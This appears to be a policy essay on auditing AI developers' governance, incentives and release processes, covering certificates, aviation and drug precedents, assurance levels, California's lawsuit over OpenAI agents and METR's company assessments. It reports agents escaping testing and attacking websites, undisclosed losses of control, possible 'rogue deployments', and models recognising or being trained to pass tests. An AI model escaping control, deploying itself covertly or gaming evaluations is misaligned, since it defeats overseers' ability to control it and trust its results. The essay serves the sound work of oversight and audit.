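Neither Apollo nor METR appears to have reported on this work by early December 2026. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. It has not given a start date, but even if its team had started on the day of the announcement, four months of work would last until mid-March 2027.

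### How long a certificate stays good

Suppose that these assessments go well and an auditor certifies a product. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, in which the auditor keeps checking whether the validity conditions still hold. A certificate that the model refuses requests for help with chemical weapons might have conditions like these, which are an illustration and not part of their proposal:

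| What happens | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| The developer rewords the system instructions | Reruns the refusal test before release |
| The developer trains the model further | Reruns the test and inspects the new data |
| The developer removes or replaces a filter | Suspends the certificate until new tests are complete |
| The developer gives the model a new tool, such as a web browser | Checks whether the old test still covers how people use the product |
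| The developer changes who can approve a release | Reviews the approval process, even though the product is the same |
| Users find a reliable way around the refusals | Suspends the certificate, although the developer has changed nothing |

The last row is easy to overlook, but a certificate can go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers learn. Tests can also go out of date from one model to the next. OpenAI notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor. An auditor should therefore set an expiry date as well as a list of triggers.

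The triggers matter because small risks accumulate over many updates. Suppose a developer updates its product 20 times a year, and each update independently has a 2% chance of breaking the certified property. The chance that the property survives all 20 updates is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If nobody repairs any faults, there is therefore about a one in three chance that the certificate is false by the end of the year. To stay at least 95% sure that the property still held, the auditor would have to retest after every second update, or about every five weeks.

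If the developer tests each update and withdraws any that fail, the result depends on how many of the breakages its tests catch. This table shows the chance that the certificate is still true after 20 updates:

| Chance that an update breaks the property | No tests | Tests catch 60% of breakages | Tests catch 99% of breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 67% | 85% | 99.6% |
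| 5% | 36% | 67% | 99.0% |

All of these inputs are guesses. Nobody has published measurements of how often updates break safety properties, and a regulator or auditor could help a good deal by collecting them.

The assumption of independence also hides differences between developers. If half of them never break the property, and each update by the other half has a 4% chance of breaking it, the average is still 2%. But at the end of the year, all of the first group's certificates are still true, while only 44% of the second group's are. An assessor who knows only the average can't tell which group a product belongs to, so they would have to examine the developer.

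### Industries that certify the maker as well

Other industries certify the product and its maker separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when an aircraft's design meets the agency's safety standards. It issues a production certificate when a manufacturer shows that its organisation and quality system can build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

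An accident in January 2024 showed why the second certificate is necessary. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. Inspecting the design again would not have revealed the missing bolts. The board also found that the FAA's inspections of Boeing had been ineffective, so certifying the maker is not enough if the inspectors do their work badly.

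The regulation of medicines comes closer to the institution-inclusive definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine on evidence that it is safe and effective, and also inspects factories for good manufacturing practice. Under US law, a medicine counts as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow this practice, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. The FDA's reason is that tests cover only a small sample. A company might test 100 tablets from a batch of two million, and has to rely on a sound process for the rest. A manufacturer also needs the FDA's approval before it makes a major change to production, but can list minor changes in an annual report.

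The most useful precedent for AI may be the FDA's treatment of medical devices that contain machine learning. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of such a device submit it with a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks that the plan describe the planned changes, set out how the maker will make and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but shouldn't release any that fail the plan's tests. Changes outside the plan generally need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

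A language model could have a similar plan. For example, the developer might be free to reword the system instructions as long as the model still refused 999 in 1,000 of the chemical-weapons requests, but would need the auditor's approval for a new round of training. Unlike a certificate that lapses with every edit, this plan would let the developer make small changes quickly, under rules that someone outside the company had already examined.

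The most basic of the comparison's several weaknesses is that AI developers hardly have the problem that production certificates largely exist to address. Factories make mistakes when they build the same design many times, but copies of a model's weights are identical, and a hash can confirm it. Differences arise between versions of a model, and in aviation a new version would count as a change to the design. An AI production certificate would therefore certify how well the developer makes design changes, so the medical-device plans are a better precedent than the factory inspections.

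Medical devices usually have a narrow purpose, though. Doctors can often establish whether a program that looks for strokes on brain scans was right. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no agreed measure of alignment across them, so a plan could cover only specific properties. Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The FAA and FDA have legal powers to demand records and take products off the market, whereas Apollo and METR have access to OpenAI by agreement.

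### The next update

All of these methods examine past updates or promises about future ones. Suppose an auditor checks 20 past updates and finds that the developer followed its process every time. That is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer that skipped the process for 14% of its updates would still have a 5% chance of producing 20 clean ones in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the next update will be like the earlier ones, but unusual updates are the most likely to go wrong. A company that follows its process in a quiet year may not follow it when a rival launches a product, money runs short or a new chief executive takes over. It can also rewrite the process, as Anthropic did when it removed its requirement to pause, and then follow the new version faithfully.

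Technical controls can make it harder to bypass an audit. The release system could refuse to load any model whose hash lacks an auditor's signature, and an outsider could test that it does. But someone at the company can still change the system or authorise an exception. Whether they do depends on what they stand to gain and who can stop them, and the records of past updates are limited evidence about either.

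## Auditing a developer's incentives and oversight

To learn what a developer's staff stand to gain and who can stop them, an auditor needs more than the files on model updates. Contracts and bonus plans show how staff are paid. Board resolutions and job descriptions show who can stop a launch, but sometimes the only record of that power is in the settings that determine whose login can halt a training run.

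### What people stand to gain

This table lists incentives that an auditor could document, with a pattern in each that would justify further questions.

| What to check | Records to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | Bonus plans, share grants, promotion criteria | A team's bonus depends on launching by a set date, and none of it depends on safety results |
| Executive pay | Contracts, minutes of the board committee that sets pay | The chief executive gains from growth and loses nothing after a serious incident |
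| Product metrics | The list of reward signals, the measures that staff bring to release meetings | The same measure of user approval counts in training and in the release decision |
| Revenue and listing pressure | Forecasts for investors, loan terms, drafts of stock market filings | A forecast assumes that a model will go on sale before its safety tests can finish |
| Competitors' release dates | Every version of the launch calendar, messages explaining the changes | The launch moves forward after news of a rival's product, and tests disappear from the schedule |

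OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates the problem with product metrics, because users' clicks counted in both training and the A/B test. A stock market listing adds pressure from shareholders, but US law also requires listed companies to publish what their top executives earn, so outsiders could check that without the company's permission. Safety staff need the same scrutiny as everyone else, since a safety lead who owns many company shares may lose money by delaying a launch.

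It is much harder to show that an incentive changed a decision, because the auditor would have to know what the same people would have decided without it. People seldom write down that they approved a model to get a bonus, and they may not realise that the bonus influenced them.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, he claims that the company rushed the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. To show that OpenAI cut safety testing short because of the conference, an auditor would need the test plan from before OpenAI chose the date and a list of the tests it completed. Even with both, the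 auditor could not rule out that OpenAI would have dropped the same tests anyway because it thought them unnecessary.

Comparing many decisions helps only a little in detecting the effect of competitive pressure. Suppose a developer made 40 releases, 20 of them within two weeks of a rival's launch. It skipped a planned safety test for five of those 20 and for two of the other 20. Even if rival launches made no difference, at least five of the seven skipped tests would fall near a rival's launch about one time in five, so the pattern is only weak evidence of pressure. Few developers make enough major releases for this comparison to be conclusive.

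A developer could use a blind review to measure more directly how commercial pressure affects its release decisions. It would give the safety evidence for each model to a second group of reviewers who don't know the launch date, the revenue forecast or what rivals are doing, and record whether they would release the model. If they would have held back six of 30 models and the company held back only one of those six, the auditor has five decisions to ask about. Some may have good explanations, since the people who made them may also have known more about the model's benefits.

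### Who can stop a run or a release

For every training run and release, the developer should be able to name the people who can stop it, including at night and when the chief executive disagrees. A charter may give this power to a safety committee while the computer system accepts the command only from engineers, so the auditor should ask someone who holds the power to use it in a drill. An organisation chart would not have shown how slowly OpenAI's staff would respond to the alert on 20 September.

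The safety lead's objections to releases are more informative than a log of stopped releases or a record of approvals, which are equally hard to interpret. If the lead objected to eight of 50 releases and the company went ahead with all eight, the lead probably has little power. If the lead never objected, the auditor should find out whether the safety team had enough time and access to find problems.

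An auditor could pick ten incidents from the engineers' logs, including some that never became public, and use board papers and minutes to find out when each one reached the board and how managers described it. If engineers recorded a loss of control and the board read about a "testing anomaly", the directors could not have overseen the problem properly.

California's SB 53 should produce some records of staff dissent. It requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the channel is empty, staff could have no worries or they could distrust it, so the auditor should also check whether the company later promoted, moved or dismissed people who objected openly. The reasons for those decisions can be disputed. *Fired OpenAI employees question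 the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

The auditor also needs to know who can change the developer's commitments. Anthropic removed its requirement to pause training without needing outside consent. SB 53 makes such changes slightly harder by requiring a large developer to follow its published safety framework and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A commitment to someone outside the company is even harder to change. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report,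 says the agreement requires an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. OpenAI could not lawfully abolish that committee just by editing its own policy.

### An audit department inside the company

Someone has to collect these records regularly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers set up an internal audit department, as listed companies and banks already do. Its staff usually work for the company but report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they check.

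The department could check controls at three levels:

- Model-level audits examine, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how a model really behaves. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, can delay releases and go out of date fastest.
- System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access to the weights, logging and incident response. They can establish whether the company would notice a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed.
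- Governance-level audits examine board oversight, release decisions, compliance with safety commitments and the accuracy of public statements. They rely mostly on documents and interviews, so they are the cheapest.

Gomez and colleagues list board oversight, safety committees, release gates, escalation and override controls as governance matters to audit. They say that competition can speed up deployment and reduce spending on safety, but their list leaves out pay and launch targets, which an internal auditor would have to add.

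The company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees can examine secret material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm appears more independent but knows the company less well, and it would need access to material that could be dangerous if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues favour an audit chief who works for the company and brings in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, began with an outside firm, moved to a mixed team and had a largely in-house one by 2024.

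Internal auditors have incentives too, so Gomez and colleagues want to insulate them from rewards tied to developing or deploying models. That would be difficult if the company pays all its staff partly in shares.

Companies in other industries typically audit their riskiest areas every year and their safest every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure that frontier developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for governance, with more frequent audits of models where the risk is highest. After a surprise, such as a release without the required safety approval, they recommend a quick review of six to eight weeks. Automated checks could run continuously on systems such as monitoring. Auditing everything more often would take time from the safety staff,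 who have to answer the auditors' questions.

Auditors' conclusions depend on what they can see. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and written procedures show whether its controls could work. To find out whether staff follow the procedures, auditors need interviews, incident records and demonstrations of the work. Without these, they can report only that the controls look well designed. To check the models and systems themselves, they also need technical evidence such as logs and test results. A governance audit doesn't need the model's weights, so it is less likely to leak a company's most dangerous secrets, though leaked interview notes could still badly embarrass the company.

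### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Organisations can already have their "AI management system" certified against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct failures. Its list of controls includes a process for reporting concerns. An accredited certifier reviews the documents and checks that the organisation follows them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with annual visits in between.

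The certificate shows that this system exists and meets the standard, within a scope that the organisation defines. It doesn't show that any model is safe or aligned. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, because each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. For example, one developer might refuse to release a model that helps with one in 1,000 chemical-weapons requests, while another might release one that helps with one in 20. Both could hold the certificate if they assessed the risk and documented their decisions properly.

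The standard also doesn't require a developer to keep any particular safety promise. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and 13 months later it removed its requirement to pause, which the standard allows. The certificate is still some evidence of good governance, since a company that never assesses its risks should fail the audit. However, the standard lets the company decide many things that matter for alignment, including what executives gain from a launch and whether a safety lead can prevent one.

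Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that developers' outside assurance consisted mostly of security certificates and tests of particular models. They found little evidence that it extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

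Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports his allegation that the company did not implement the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

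OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press in a statement that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the claims (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

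An auditor could settle some of this from records, for example by comparing the framework with the monitoring logs to see whether OpenAI broke its own rules when it did not monitor the models' reasoning in the July tests. If the counts of 80 and 27 cover the same kind of event, the public heard about only about a third of the incidents. International Business Times UK notes that the 80 are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks, so the auditor would need both lists to compare them.

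The claim about culture is harder to test because it concerns causes. OpenAI's leaders let the tests resume in July without knowing how significant the late-May warning was. That could happen at a company that put growth first, or at one that meant well but had poor communication between teams. Records showing that managers refused requests for more security staff, or kept to a schedule over engineers' objections, would support Bonta's explanation.

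Former employees' statements are also some evidence. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, said publicly that safety culture had taken a back seat, according to Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. But he said this more than two years before the attack, and the article's author is suing the company.

OpenAI has some support for its point that the problem extends beyond one company. Days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But failures at other companies would not show that OpenAI followed its own policies.

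The suit may also change OpenAI's incentives. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might instead count, for example, a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. The company probably has more to fear from an order to change its practices or give up profits.

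A lawsuit can reach records that an auditor working by agreement cannot, because a court can compel a company to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath. But it comes after the harm, and the case may settle without establishing what happened. If Bonta proves his claims, OpenAI's models would fail the institution-inclusive definition of alignment for the period concerned, however well they did in tests. A win for OpenAI would show that it had not broken these laws or that the state could not prove it had, but not that its governance was sound.

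### When the paperwork is in order

Any checklist rewards companies for producing the records it asks for. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident-response policies when attackers broke into its systems in 2017. Investigators found that the attackers had exploited known vulnerabilities that Equifax had left unpatched. Gomez and colleagues cite the case as a warning about governance audits, because Equifax's oversight looked sound on paper.

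An AI developer could do the same thing more deliberately, for example by setting up a safety committee that meets every month and never refuses anything, or by writing up a few mild objections so that the dissent log is not empty. The developer also knows when the auditors are coming, much as a model may recognise a test. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" even if nobody intends to deceive.

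Auditors can examine a developer's conduct as well as its documents. They can choose which incidents to review, run unannounced drills and compare records that staff made for different purposes. A real safety review should leave calendar entries, messages and computer logs, and faking all of these would require several people to keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own criteria, so that the company can't choose the questions. These methods make sham oversight harder to stage, though a determined company with a lazy auditor could still get away with it.

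Developers can also train models to pass known tests. Adding an audit of the company doesn't remove this problem, but the developer then has to deceive the auditors as well as the people testing the model.

### Certifying what a company will do

A developer's governance as a whole, like its next update, is hard to predict, though Gomez and colleagues rate governance findings as the slowest to go out of date because structures and lines of authority rarely change. That may hold for banks, but Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, but an annual audit would have had little chance of keeping up.

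Conditions on a certificate's validity can help catch some changes in a developer's governance between audits. Suppose one soundly governed developer in ten becomes unsound within a year. With only annual audits, 10% of the certificates would be false by the day before the next audit. If developers had to report events such as a new chief executive or a rewritten policy, and these reports let the auditor catch 70% of the changes immediately, the figure would fall to 3%.

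The reports would not show that a company had given in to new pressure if its people and policies stayed the same. An auditor can look for earlier occasions when safety and money conflicted, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives could also rehearse a harder case, in which a model fails its safety test a week before a rival's launch and investors are waiting. But they would know it was a rehearsal, in which the right decision would not lose the company any money.

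Constraints that outsiders can enforce are better evidence about the future than good intentions. If OpenAI's agreement with Bonta requires a safety committee, an auditor can be fairly confident that the company will have one next year, even without knowing who will run the company. The certificate would then cover the committee's existence and powers, but not the quality of its decisions.

### Sound by which standard?

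"Soundly governed" has no agreed meaning. An auditor could ask whether the developer follows its own policies, obeys the law, or serves the public interest, and the same company could meet one of these standards and fail another.

An auditor can most easily check whether a developer follows its own policies, because the developer has already written the standard. But this check favors developers that promise little. A developer that never promised to pause can't break that promise, and one that finds a promise inconvenient can delete it. The best reply to this objection is that customers and regulators can compare published policies, and auditors can tell them which developers keep their promises.

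The law is the same for every competitor in the same place, and courts can settle disputes about it. But it often lags behind the technology, and a practice that is illegal in California may be legal elsewhere. A company can also obey every law and still be reckless in ways legislators have not considered. Supporters of using the law as the audit standard can reply that private auditors have no mandate to impose stricter rules than those set by an elected legislature.

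People mostly care about the public interest, and a standard that ignored it would let a company cause great harm as long as its paperwork was in order. But people disagree deeply about what the public interest requires. Some think releasing powerful AI quickly would serve the public best, and others think stopping would. An auditor who certified one view would be taking a political side. One could reply that the standard need not cover the whole dispute, since nearly everyone would agree that a company should not hide a serious danger from the people it affects.

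OpenAI's critics have used all three standards. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had by then made legally binding, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's suit relies on state law. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, argues that OpenAI has abandoned its charitable mission for profit. It wants Bonta to revisit the 2025 deal, which it says doesn't adequately protect that mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta had approved the company's structure under a different standard.

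Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check a company against its own stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Their audits would cover harms to users and other people but wouldn't test the public interest separately. A certificate could report each result separately and let readers decide which matters most. For example, it could show that a developer had followed its policy of 8 July, had broken no law the auditor checked, and lagged behind its competitors in protecting staff who object.

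A company that gave its board false information or told the public about safeguards that don't exist, for example, would fail nearly any of these standards. An auditor could certify that they found no such failures without first deciding what the public interest requires. People who hold the institution-inclusive definition would probably want more than that before calling a model aligned, and they would have to agree on how much more. People who hold the model-only definition have a similar dispute, since they still have to decide whose intentions the model should follow.

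## What outside assessors have been allowed to check

Auditors can apply a standard only to what a company lets them see, and for years that was mostly models. OpenAI has let independent testers try early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it coordinated outside tests of abilities such as scheming, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. In 2026, assessors began to get more access to the companies themselves, including internal data, unreleased models and staff.

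### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts on the company's word.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
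| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | That the records sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company followed its own release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
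| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers could not foresee | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even if it tried to evade them |

An AAL-1 auditor may read an organisation chart and interview a few key staff, but learns only how the company's processes worked for one system. AAL-2 is the lowest level that covers the organisation in any depth. The auditor reads release checklists and records of past incidents, interviews people from the safety, security, policy and product teams, and compares their work with the company's policies. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3 the auditor can inspect anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several audit teams working separately, and rewards for whistleblowers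 who reveal hidden computing.

If alignment includes the developer's governance, a certificate would therefore need at least AAL-2. Someone who defines alignment as a property of the model alone could accept AAL-1 for a narrow claim about one version, but would have to take the company's word that customers are getting that version.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, a company may control its main product well while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Or it may protect its public product carefully but leave its training computers exposed, so that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without safeguards.

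In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-3 auditor has to rule out large hidden training runs, which is technically hard because it means tracking how the company uses its computers. If auditors could trace 95% of a company's computing, a run that used 10% of the total could not fit in the untraced 5%, but a fine-tuning run that used 0.1% easily could. Ruling out the smaller run would take AAL-4, which relies on chips that can prove what they have run, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and destroying sample chips to look for tampering.

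Confidentiality is another obstacle, since few companies will give outsiders full access until they can do so safely. One system that protects both sides' secrets during evaluations had handled only small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an interest in companies agreeing to more audits. But the scale also makes these organisations' own work look modest. Brundage and colleagues have not graded the engagements below and might disagree with some of the levels suggested here, which are a matter of judgement.

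### A month at four companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI.

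METR assessed the companies themselves, so the assessment did not depend on any product launch. It asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected them to get considerably better at this within months.

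METR's assessment was entity-level, but it covered only a small part of developer governance. It covered some oversight, because opportunity depends partly on how well a company watches its agents. It did not cover how the companies decide what to release or what their executives gain from a launch.

The companies could not veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. However, they had other ways to affect what readers saw:

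- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to keep good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them.

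Companies' ability to leave secretly could matter most. Suppose six companies start such an exercise, two turn out to have serious problems, and each of those two independently has a 50% chance of leaving secretly. There is then a one in four chance that both leave and the public sees a reassuring report on the other four. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but the pilot's terms would have kept a departure secret.

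METR stands by its conclusions and describes these limits itself, which makes the report more credible. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The engagement is closest to AAL-1, because METR had about a month and relied heavily on what the companies told it, though its question about whole companies went beyond what AAL-1 usually covers.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

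METR had already shown that it would publicly disagree with a company that gave it access. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research (METR, 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly worded for the purpose.

METR then spent 12 August to 29 October investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, measurements of the computing used in training, records of progress in training methods, headcounts, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive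 ones.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published estimate, in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's best estimate from test scores was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included unreleased models. Outsiders who could test only the public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

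Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted material. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He wrote that "we redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable here, since a recipe for faster AI research would be harmful if METR is right about the risk. But a company could use the same argument to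 hide almost anything about how it works, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. The report largely provides "evidence an outsider can check" if the outsider is METR, but most of that evidence is missing if the outsider is a member of the public.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, based on the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An outsider had thus collected evidence about whether a condition in a company's own policy had been met. That evidence doesn't show whether the company will then do what its policy requires. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

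This assessment resembled AAL-2 in its length and its access to documents and staff, but it addressed a single question about speed. METR did not try to establish whether people at Anthropic follow their safety procedures, which is a central part of an AAL-2 audit.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the study of acceleration, and its terms are better for readers. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR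 can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators. Those on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation on the highest tier.

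OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version of this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its internal monitoring. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

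The November agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are more open than that but fall short of Altman's promise. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those for Apollo's study of subversion at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
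| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

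The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because Apollo agreed to one study of limited scope, while METR has a general role at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise"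 that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get formal company statements about things they have learned informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to make, but says they do not meet Altman's pledge, and he seems right on both points.

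Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule restricts evidence about governance more than evidence about models, because facts about a model usually leave traces in data that Apollo can examine, whereas much of the evidence about how a company treats its safety staff comes from conversation. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager told the team to ignore a monitor's warnings. If the manager said this aloud, no log or checkpoint will contain it. If OpenAI then declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule also protects the company from rumours, which is a reason not to drop it entirely.

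The other agreements are also narrow. METR's work covers only one training run and OpenAI's monitors, and Transluce's covers only OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

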